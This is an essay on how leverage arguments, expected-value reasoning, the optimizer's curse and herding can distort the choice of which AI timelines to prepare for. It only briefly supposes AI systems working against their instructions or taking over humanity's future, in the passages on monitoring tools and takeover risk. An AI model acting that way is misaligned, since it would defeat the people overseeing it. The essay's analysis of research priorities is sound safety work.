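# How leverage arguments can systematically distort AI safety priorities

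## What a leverage argument is

A leverage argument is an argument for preparing for one possible future because effort would matter most there, even if a different future is more likely. People make such arguments when they don't have time to prepare for everything. These arguments are common in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field disagree by decades about when the most dangerous systems will arrive, and a plan that suits one arrival date can be useless for another.

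Suppose an AI safety researcher can start one of two projects. She could spend two years building monitoring tools for the AI systems that companies run today, so that engineers can catch a system working against its instructions. Or she could spend ten years setting up a research group, training students and looking for a way to design AI systems whose goals people can inspect. Both projects aim to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

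Her choice depends partly on her timelines, the field's term for beliefs about when AI will transform the world. "Short" timelines now usually means within about five years. If the transformation comes in four years, the ten-year project will be less than half finished. If it comes in twenty, the monitoring tools will be designed for systems no longer in use, but the research group will have had time to produce results.

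Each of these ways AI development could go is a scenario, and her credence in a scenario is the probability she assigns to it. Suppose her credence is 20% in the short scenario and 80% in the long one. Based on credence alone, she would start the ten-year project. But she also needs to know each scenario's leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that scenario happens. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses the word in this sense, for the expected impact of a strategy given a scenario, and keeps it separate from the scenario's probability.

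### The formula

The two quantities combine in a standard expected-value sum:

value of a plan = the sum, over all scenarios, of (credence in the scenario × the plan's effect in that scenario)

"Effect" here means the difference the plan makes compared with what would have happened without it. How good or bad a scenario is doesn't enter the sum directly. A scenario in which takeover happens whatever anyone does adds nothing to the value of a plan to prevent it, and neither does one in which everyone is safe regardless.

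Let one unit of effect be a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of AI takeover. The researcher thinks her monitoring tools would have five units of effect if timelines are short, because few people would have had time to build anything similar. She thinks her research group would have one unit of effect if timelines are long, because by then it would be one of many.

| Plan | Effect if short (credence 20%) | Effect if long (credence 80%) | Value |
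|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 5 | 0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Ten-year project | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

So the two-year project comes out ahead, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will do no good. This is because the short scenario has five times the leverage, and the odds against it are only four to one. With a credence of 10% in the short scenario, she would need its leverage to be more than nine times as high, and with a credence of 1%, more than ninety-nine times.

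### How the argument took hold in AI safety

Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a formal version of the argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving twenty to seventy years out. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to that chance. The value of one extra unit of work is therefore proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will have received by its deadline. A problem with an early deadline receives less work, so an extra year spent on it is worth more.

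That gives a comparison with three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two scenarios. The second, n, compares how relevant today's work would be, assuming that people see nearby problems more clearly. The third compares the total effort. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon scenario was worth around three times as much as work on the later one, even though the later scenario was four to five times as likely.

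He then built a second model in which work attracts more work. If the total effort on a problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, someone who adds 1% to it today has still added 1% at the deadline, however distant. The comparison then depends on the ratio between the amounts of work the two problems have received so far. His colleagues' median estimate of that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on AI arriving later about one and a half times as valuable as work on AI arriving soon. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and put the truth somewhere between them. He drew only a weak conclusion, that the field should probably pay more attention to AI arriving soon, and he warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's might reverse it.

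The question reached a wider audience in November 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked it in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. His timelines had been shortening, and he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He asked what, besides probability, should tilt a person towards plans for short or for long timelines. His example was neglect. If timelines are short, fewer people are working on the problem, so perhaps he should be systematically more inclined to act as if they are short. He said he was very unsure how the considerations balanced.

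An act-as-if assumption is a claim that someone takes as true for planning, whatever credence she gives it. It is a shortcut that replaces the formula, and it is often harmless. In the table above, a researcher who assumed short timelines would pick the two-year project, and so would one who used the formula. Suppose we add a three-year project that would achieve 3 units if timelines are short and 0.9 if they are long. Its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32, which is higher than that of either other project. The researcher who assumes short timelines would still pick the two-year project, because she only compares what the projects achieve if timelines are short, which is 5 units for the two-year project and 3 for the three-year one.

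### The considerations on each side

Since 2020, people in the field have drawn up longer and longer lists of reasons why effort might matter more in one scenario than another. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) briefly summarizes most of the recurring arguments.

Arguments for prioritising short timelines usually start from neglectedness. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will get the chance to contribute, and few people currently take a near-term arrival seriously, so those who do have unusual influence. Marginal leverage is high, meaning that one more person or dollar adds a lot because so little effort is already going there. Part of the neglect arises because a later deadline leaves more time for work. Suppose a hundred researchers expect AI in either eight years or sixteen, with equal probability, and their number never grows. They split evenly between the two scenarios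 at first, and if AI hasn't arrived after eight years, they all work on the later one. The early scenario would have received 400 researcher-years of work by its deadline and the late one 1,200. To give the two scenarios equal amounts, all hundred would have to spend the first eight years on the early one.

Predictability is another reason to prioritise short timelines. If AI arrives within three years, today's leading companies will probably build it, with methods that resemble today's, under governments whose members are already known. Safety researchers can design for those conditions, but they know much less about what to design for if the decisive systems come from a company that doesn't exist yet, using a technique nobody has invented.

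Another consideration is option value, the value of being able to change course later. The researcher with two projects can do the two-year one first and, if advanced AI has not yet arrived, start the ten-year one and finish it in year twelve. She loses little by this if timelines turn out to be twenty years. If she starts with the ten-year project and timelines turn out to be short, she will run out of time before she can start the two-year one.

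Delaney also lists a consideration he calls firefighting. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may still think that most of the danger comes from the short scenario. In an invented example, if the short scenario has 20% credence and a 50% chance of takeover, and the long scenario has 80% credence and a 10% chance, the short scenario contributes 10 percentage points of risk and the long one 8. But a scenario can be more dangerous without offering more leverage. A large risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to work on it, so this consideration also requires that effort can reduce the larger risk.

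On the other hand, many people who work on AI safety are young and will have more skill, seniority and contacts in ten years than they have now. This growing career capital is worth most if timelines are long enough to use it. Some work also has serial dependencies. Each step has to finish before the next can begin, so extra staff can't shorten the sequence. An international agreement may need years of negotiation before anyone signs it. A politician usually wins local office before national office, and a movement that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows most in its later years. Serial dependencies limit the argument from option value, because people who postpone such work may not have enough time left to finish it.

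Delaney gives three more reasons to focus on longer timelines. The current US administration may be unusually unreceptive to safety regulation, so political work might go better under a later one. People who think disaster is very likely may see a decent chance of survival only if timelines are long. And the best futures may take time to prepare for, although he notes that more time could also let autocracies take the lead in AI development.

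He thought the reasons for focusing on short timelines seemed a bit stronger. He suggested that people should perhaps focus on their 30th-percentile timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Someone who ignored leverage might plan around the 50% date instead. He called this suggestion very simplistic and added that, in theory, people should weigh the effect of their actions across all timelines. He also pointed out that two people with identical credences may rightly choose differently. An employee of a leading AI company can do something useful this year, while a school pupil mostly can't. Leverage therefore depends on the person making the effort as well as on the scenario.

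All of these considerations depend on a deadline, and the arrival of some level of AI may be the wrong one. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) argued that people who discuss timelines usually ask what AI can do, but should ask what humans can do to shape the outcome. The last useful moment for some kinds of safety work could fall well before the systems it concerns exist, just as an applicant can influence a university admission only until the application deadline, which falls well before the first day of term.

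Leverage arguments can also be about the difficulty of the technical problem rather than dates. In most fields, engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that if this method also works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should generally concentrate on the cases where it fails, for instance because nobody can see the fault in time. The argument requires that these cases contain most of the deaths that extra work could prevent, even if they aren't the most likely cases.

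### The case for counting leverage

Preparing only for the most probable scenario is also an act-as-if assumption, because it treats that scenario as certain. This method gives the right answer only if effort matters about equally in every scenario. Suppose someone is 70% confident that AI companies will prevent takeover without her help. Preparing for that scenario means doing nothing, which has no value however confident she is. Similarly, drivers wear seat belts even though nearly every journey ends without a crash, because a belt is useful only when there is one.

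Differences in leverage can also be larger than the differences in credence that people argue over. A researcher who moves from 20% to 30% on short timelines has changed her odds by a factor of about 1.7. The median estimate among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was that the later problem would receive ten times as much work as the sooner one. If that is even roughly right, a field that debates only the probabilities is neglecting the larger factor. Delaney thinks people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likelier than to where they can have more impact.

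The formula is sound, but people can estimate its inputs badly or leave part of it out. Estimates of leverage are mostly guesswork. Forethought's rough figures favour shorter timelines for some researchers than for funders, and Forethought says a slightly different model could have changed them. Many people who reason alike may crowd into one scenario until an extra person there adds very little. A researcher may assign the highest leverage to whichever scenario needs her skills, or combine so many act-as-if assumptions that she is planning for a world she would call very unlikely if asked. A scenario with a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if its imagined payoff is enormous. Likely scenarios can get too little work because each person thinks effort matters slightly less there. Someone who plans around a scenario for years may come to think it more likely without seeing any new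 evidence.

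## How errors in estimating leverage become errors in priorities

The researcher choosing between two projects put her leverage at five units if timelines are short and one unit if they are long. Each figure is roughly the product of at least three estimates: how far her work could lower the risk of takeover, how much of that work other people would do without her, and how good the future would be if takeover never happens. If she leaves one out, she in effect assumes it is the same in every scenario.

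That assumption can change which scenario comes out ahead, as in this invented comparison between AI arriving in 2027 and in 2035:

| Part of leverage | 2027 | 2035 | Ahead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in takeover risk if nobody else does the work | 1 unit | 2 units | 2035 |
| Chance that nobody else does it | 75%, leaving 0.75 | 30%, leaving 0.60 | 2027 |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.2, giving 0.15 | 0.3, giving 0.18 | 2035 |

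Value here runs from 0, for a future after takeover, to 1, for the best future anyone could achieve. Someone who considers only what the work could do will pick 2035. If she also considers how many other people will be working on the problem by then, she will switch to 2027. If she then considers how good a future she would be saving, she will switch back to 2035. The usual argument from neglectedness accounts for other people's work but not for how good that future would be.

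Even the figures for other people's work are simplified, because colleagues can make her work more useful as well as less necessary. For example, a monitoring tool does more good at a company that employs staff to read its alerts.

### Three dates for automated AI research

MacAskill and Taylor think the debate about timelines has neglected the value of the future, and most of the numbers in their note for Forethought are estimates of it. They compare three scenarios, in which AI systems can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

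In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very likely gets there first. Progress then speeds up sharply, mostly through better software, which AI systems can improve faster than anyone can build chip factories. Governments have no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI. In the 2035 scenario, the US is still more likely to lead, though China has a substantial chance, and governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress probably speeds up more gradually.

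The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if takeover doesn't happen

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability that takeover doesn't happen

Research on keeping AI systems under control has takeover impact. Work to stop a small group from using AI to seize power has trajectory impact, so its value depends on whether humanity avoids takeover. Suppose that, if humanity avoids takeover, such work would add 0.03 to the value of the future in a scenario where the chance of avoiding it is 50%, and 0.02 in one where the chance is 80%. Multiplying each gain by the chance of avoiding takeover gives 0.015 and 0.016, so the smaller improvement is worth slightly more in expectation.

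To estimate the value of the future, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all of it lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that certain failures during the next century would prevent those futures. Each then estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given no takeover and none of the failures listed above it in the table.

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
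|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

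"Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars between great powers and engineered pandemics. Values are "good enough" if the people who hold them would arrive at an excellent future after careful thought. Reflection fails if, for instance, people permanently fix their values before examining them. Bargaining fails if groups with different values can't strike deals that suit them all. MacAskill and Taylor also included the chance of a near-best future if all of this goes well. They had no strong opinion about how that chance varied with timelines, so they set it to 1 throughout.

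Taylor calculated the first figure in the table, 76%, from her estimates for the 2027 scenario. She gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 22% if the US has that lead and 50% if China does. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. Multiplying the figures in the column gives 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

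Her 2045 column contains a slip. The four figures multiply to about 0.157 rather than the printed 0.14, though 2045 still comes last.

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are between a third and a fifth of Taylor's, mostly because he is far less hopeful that people with good enough values will hold power. This difference matters less than its size suggests, because which scenario has the most leverage depends only on ratios, and lowering the value of the future by the same factor in every scenario leaves those ratios unchanged.

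The break-even point between 2027 and 2035 timelines is the 2035 value divided by the 2027 value. That is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 using Taylor's figures and 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.54, using MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one unit on 2035 timelines has more leverage on 2027 timelines only if she could cut it by more than 1.29 units there, or 1.54 using MacAskill's figures. To prefer 2045 to 2035, she would have to cut risk by 58% more on 2045 timelines using MacAskill's figures and 93% more using Taylor's, or about 75% more once the slip is corrected.

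These thresholds don't account for how likely she thinks each date is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, both thresholds for the earlier date double, to about 2.6 and 3.1.

### Why direct workers and funders get different advice

Whether someone clears those thresholds depends on how much she could do and how much others will do anyway, and the note doesn't quantify either. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once would clear them. If AI arrives in 2027, there won't be time to train many newcomers, so skilled people will be scarcer than money. They advise these experienced researchers and policymakers to focus on shorter timelines.

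The same shortage gives funders a reason to favour later scenarios, because a foundation will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Suppose a funder could usefully spend only 30% of its money on the 2027 scenario but all of it by 2035. By Taylor's figures, each dollar spent on 2027 would have to cut takeover risk more than four times as much as a dollar spent on 2035 (1.29 ÷ 0.3) for 2027 to be the better focus. A slower speed-up might also leave a period in which AI systems can do a human researcher's job and remain under control, and a funder could then hire as many as it could afford. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend that people who work on trajectory impact focus on dates such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare.

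Growth is the hardest factor to account for. According to the note, the effective altruism community, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their 2027 level by 2035. A larger community can reduce more risk in total, but it leaves less for each extra person to do, and governments will probably also be spending more by then.

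I would put more weight on the note's formulas than on its recommendations.

The thresholds of 1.29 and 1.54 are much smaller than the tenfold difference in total effort that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated between sooner and later arrival. If differences in effort are anywhere near that large, the unquantified part of leverage will determine the outcome in most cases.

### How little it takes to reverse the ranking

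MacAskill and Taylor began the exercise expecting the future to be most valuable on long timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China was to dominate if AI arrived late. They warn that short timelines could easily have ranked first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on a different day. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

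The table supports the warning. Taylor's lead for 2035 over 2027 is the product of four ratios: 1.05 for concentration of power, 0.99 for other catastrophes, 1.14 for good enough values and 1.10 for reflection and bargaining. MacAskill's ratios, in the same order, are 1.08, 0.98, 1.22 and 1.21. In both cases, most of the lead comes from the judgements about values and reflection. Taylor describes her numbers for both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about reflection. If Taylor raised both guesses for 2027 by five percentage points and lowered both for 2035 by five, 2027 would lead by 0.25 to 0.23.

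Both of them ranked 2035 first, which is somewhat reassuring. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but they worked on the note together, and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his figures.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors like these can make an estimate too high or too low. But people who follow a leverage argument choose the scenario with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

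Suppose five scenarios all have a true leverage of 1.0. A researcher estimates each one separately, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will be too high unless all five come out too low, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On average, it will be about 1.58. If she picks the scenario with the highest estimate, she will on average expect about 58% more from it than she will get, even though it is no better than the others.

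The exaggeration grows with the number of options. When the options have equal true value, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reprinted in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the bias can't be in the opposite direction on average. Here, "the pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

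1. The pick's true value is no higher than the best's, so the pick's overestimate is at least as large as its estimate minus the best's true value.
2. The pick's estimate is no lower than the best's estimate, so that difference is at least as large as the error in the best's estimate.
3. The error in the best's estimate averages zero, because every estimate is unbiased. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

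The exaggeration is largest when the options' true values are equal. If one scenario has much higher leverage than the others, it will usually win on merit and the exaggeration will be smaller. But the exaggeration shrinks more slowly as the gap between options grows than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later corrected their figures, which came from a faulty simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations rather than 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

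Errors that affect every scenario equally do less harm than errors specific to one scenario. If a researcher overrates her own ability by the same amount in every scenario, all her estimates rise together and the wrong scenario is no more likely to rank first. A bad guess about how many people will be working on safety in 2035 is more harmful because it affects only some scenarios. Leverage estimates are also less constrained than credences, which must sum to one. A researcher who raises one credence must lower another, but she can raise her leverage estimate for one scenario as far as she likes without changing the rest.

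The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse affects the estimate but doesn't necessarily make the choice bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best guess. But a leverage argument depends on the size of the estimate as well as its rank. The researcher with two projects chose correctly only if leverage is more than four times as high when timelines are short, and she estimated that it is five times as high. If the true figure is three, she has picked the wrong project, even though she was right that leverage is higher when timelines are short.

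When some estimates are noisier than others, ranking options by their estimates becomes less reliable. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal about comparing charities, simulates 30 projects whose true effects all come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was the wrong choice in most runs. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and funded the top grounded one would have saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who funded the project with the highest estimate.

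Similarly, a scenario can rank first by luck. This is more likely the less anyone knows about it, because the errors in its estimated leverage are larger. It isn't obvious whether this favours long or short timelines. Nobody can describe the companies or methods of 2045, but a sudden speed-up in 2027 would also be unprecedented.

Specialists make related mistakes even when they have data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to design a decision rule. All but two estimated the rule's benefits with a method that tends to exaggerate them for much the same reason.

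### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what a sensible person would have guessed before doing the analysis:

corrected estimate = α × raw estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²)

When the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, α is close to 1 and the estimate changes little. As the errors grow, α falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the prior. In titotal's simulation the prior was zero lives, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded project (α = 0.8) and 50 for a speculative one (α = 0.2). With this correction, the top estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, and the simulated donor chose correctly about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

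The correction can also change the ranking of scenarios. Suppose the prior for leverage is 1.0 and true leverage varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher estimates 1.6 for a scenario she knows well, with an error of 0.25, and 2.0 for one she knows badly, with an error of 1.0. The corrected estimates are 1.48 and 1.2, so the familiar scenario now ranks higher.

The correction works because the corrected figure already accounts for how often luck produces an estimate that high. Choosing the highest corrected figure then adds no bias, provided that the prior and the spreads are right.

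That condition is hard to meet. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions would come from. titotal makes the same objection about charities, arguing that nobody observes the true effects, so nobody can measure how much they vary or how large the errors are. The right correction also depends on whether the errors are shared, whether extreme values are common, and how much checking people have already done.

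GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single trial. For the leverage of safety research under 2035 timelines, there is not even one trial. A researcher could repeat her estimates a month later without looking at the old ones. This would reveal some of the noise MacAskill and Taylor warn about, but not any mistake she makes every time.

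People also disagree about how much correction is appropriate. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about how effective altruists set priorities, argues that the curse is most worrying where uncertainty is large and poorly understood, and disputes the proposed Bayesian fixes. A commenter on titotal's post replied that causes differ so much in their true impact that the curse matters less than other problems. In the formula's terms, the commenter is claiming that the true values are widely spread, so α should be close to 1. Defenders of leverage arguments can make the same claim if they think leverage really varies tenfold between scenarios, but they then need evidence for that spread other than the noisy estimates they are trying to correct.

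### Why leverage is harder to check than probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. In January 2028 we will know whether this happened, though there may be some argument over definitions. After she has made a few dozen such forecasts, anyone can check whether the events she called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time.

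Now suppose she claims that two years of her work would lower takeover risk by five in a million if AI arrives by then. If AI arrives and there is no takeover, there probably wouldn't have been one without her work either. If there is a takeover, her work may still have lowered the risk by as much as she said. If AI doesn't arrive by then, her claim is about a scenario that never occurred. To check her claim, she would have to compare the world with her work to the world without it, and she can see only one of them.

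Smith and Winkler noted that the true value of a chosen option usually stays unknown, though someone who makes many decisions can compare her average result with her average estimate. But a researcher chooses a career direction only a few times, and the results she cares about may never be measurable.

Experts don't seem to be naturally good at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He found that the experts showed overconfidence, hindsight bias, and self-serving bias in their counterfactual reasoning. Every leverage estimate is a counterfactual claim, and the person making it often has a stake in the answer.

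*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that no observable outcome can settle, including what would have happened if someone had acted differently. It scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to be accurate too. On questions with known answers, people scored this way did as well as people scored on the outcomes themselves, and both groups beat a control group.

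*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed the method for questions about human extinction and similar disasters, where feedback on accuracy is slow. It included scoring estimates of how much different measures would reduce the risk, which is close to leverage. This is probably better than leaving such estimates unscored. But the method rewards agreement, so if a whole panel believes the same weak argument about neglectedness, its members can score well by repeating it.

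Some parts of a leverage estimate are ordinary forecasts. Claims about how many people will work on AI safety in 2030, or how much governments will spend on it, can be checked on a known date. Experiments can measure how often a monitoring tool catches an AI system breaking its instructions, but estimating the resulting change in takeover risk still takes guesswork. The value of the future is the hardest part to check because MacAskill and Taylor's table covers failures over roughly the next century.

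## Why many people choose the same scenario

A group can waste much of its effort even if every member estimates leverage perfectly, because each estimate describes what one person would add to existing work and goes out of date as soon as other people act on it.

### A hundred people and two scenarios

Suppose 100 people are about to choose between scenarios A and B, and nobody is working on either yet. Multiplying credence by leverage gives 1.0 for the first small amount of effort in A and 0.8 for the first small amount in B. After that, returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model:

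value of n people in A = 1.0 × ln(1 + n)

value of m people in B = 0.8 × ln(1 + m)

All 100 people do the same calculation, find that A is worth more, and choose it. Together they achieve ln(101), or about 4.6. If 56 of them had chosen A and 44 had chosen B, they would have achieved 4.04 + 3.05, or about 7.1. By all choosing A, they achieve about 35% less than they could have, even though they were all right that the first person would achieve more in A than in B.

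The split is best when an extra person would add the same amount in either scenario. That means 1 ÷ (1 + n) = 0.8 ÷ (1 + m), which gives n = 55.7 for 100 people.

| People in A | People in B | Total value | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.62 | 35% |
| 90 | 10 | 6.43 | 9% |
| 75 | 25 | 6.94 | 2% |
| 56 | 44 | 7.09 | none |
| 0 | 100 | 3.69 | 48% |

Most of the loss comes from leaving B empty. Moving just ten people there recovers nearly three quarters of it, and having three people in A for every one in B is almost as good as the best possible split.

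The bottom row shows that if all 100 people notice that B is neglected and choose it, they end up worse off than if they had all chosen A. The argument from neglectedness is right for the first few people who act on it but wrong for the hundredth, so it can cause crowding as easily as reduce it.

The size of the loss depends on how much B is worth. If B were worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, the loss from crowding into A would be 23%, and if it were worth 0.1, only 3%. The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth person in A achieved as much as the first, everyone should choose A.

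### Average and marginal leverage

Average leverage is the total achieved in a scenario divided by the number of people working on it, while marginal leverage is what one more person would add. When all 100 people work on A, the average is 0.046, but the first person added 0.69 and the hundredth added only 0.01. The hundredth person would have added 0.55 as the first person working on B, more than fifty times as much. Even the second person should have chosen B, because a second person working on A adds only 0.41.

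The average value added per person is easier to find than the value the next person would add, because an organisation can report what it has achieved and how many people it employs. But a newcomer who relies on the average can choose a scenario where they would add less. Suppose 20 people work on A and 10 work on a third scenario, C, which is worth 0.6 to start with. The average is slightly higher in A (0.152 against 0.144), but the next person would add more in C (0.052 against 0.047).

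A funder can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that everyone who follows has the first person's leverage. Forty people in B would achieve about 3.0 in total, but multiplying the first person's 0.55 by forty gives 22.

### Reasoning alike

In the simplest case, people choose the same scenario because they start from the same information and reason in the same way. They read the same forecasts, see the same lists of considerations and ask which scenario has the highest leverage, so they would reach the same answer even if they worked independently.

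Better estimates can make this crowding worse. Suppose each of the 100 people estimates the value of A and B for herself, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 61 will choose A and 39 will choose B, and together they will achieve about 7.1, almost the maximum. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, about 92 will choose A and the total will drop to 6.3. If the errors disappear, nothing will spread people across the two scenarios, so everyone will choose A and the total will be 4.6. This isn't a reason to want worse estimates. The problem is that each person estimated which scenario would benefit more from the first person to work on it, when she needed to know which would benefit more from her work after everyone else has chosen.

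The group does even worse if all 100 people take their estimates from one widely read essay. If the essay's errors are as large as those in the first case, there is about a 61% chance that everyone chooses A and about a 39% chance that everyone chooses B.

### Copying people who may know more

People also make the same choice when they treat other people's choices as evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners think there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each has also received an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B and one favours A.

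If the diner whose tip favours A chooses first, she goes to A. The second diner works out what the first diner's tip must have been. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever tip she had, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people eat at A, although anyone who could see all the tips would choose B.

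Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this an informational cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their simplest model, two options look equally good at first, and each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p. People choose in turn, see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced. If the first two people choose the same option, the third will follow them whatever her own signal says, and so will everyone after her. The chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong option is

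(1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

With signals that are right 60% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 37%. A cascade almost certainly starts by the tenth person. If 100 people had instead revealed their signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. The cascade is wrong more often because the choices in it reflect only roughly two people's information. A modest amount of new public evidence can therefore outweigh that information and reverse the cascade.

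This describes AI safety poorly in one way, because people in the field often publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, so a newcomer can judge the argument for herself. But she sees many other choices, such as job changes and grants, without the reasons behind them. Some people in the field also worry about repeated deference. One researcher, explaining his timelines online, said that he usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades".

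The models also leave out crowding. In the restaurant example, the food is just as good with 100 diners as with one. In the two-scenario example, a person who sees twenty others choose A has some evidence that A is better, but she also knows that less work is left to do on it. A cascade should therefore stop early if people consider how many others have joined, but it can keep growing if they ask only which scenario is best.

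### Rewards for joining the crowd

Even someone who knows that B needs her more may choose A because it is better for her career. Economists have studied how career rewards affect what researchers work on.

*Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models researchers who choose projects to win as much credit as possible. Everyone knows how important and how difficult each project is, and researchers who succeed at the same project share the credit. Suppose two researchers can each choose between a project worth 1.0 and one worth 0.6, with a 50% chance of succeeding at either. If both choose the more important project, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so the expected total value is 0.75. If they split up, it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. But each researcher expects 0.375 in credit from sharing the more important project and only 0.3 from working on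 the other alone, so both choose the more important one.

Kleinberg and Oren showed that a community can correct this by giving out credit unfairly. In this example, it would have to credit the less important project as if it were worth more than 0.75. So a community that overpraises work on an unpopular problem may get better results than one that praises all work in proportion to its importance.

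*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models how the problem develops over time. A fixed supply of researchers chooses among many open problems of different known values, and whoever solves a problem first gets its value. In this model, competition sends too many researchers to the most valuable problems, and they solve them too soon. A researcher who joins a popular race considers her own chance of winning, but not that someone else would probably have solved the problem a little later anyway. The competition uses up so much value that research as a whole is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem anyone solves.

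That result depends on people still being able to work on valuable problems later. Nobody can prepare for AI arriving early once the deadline has passed. If the most valuable problem also has little time left in which to work on it, rushing to do so makes more sense than it does in the model.

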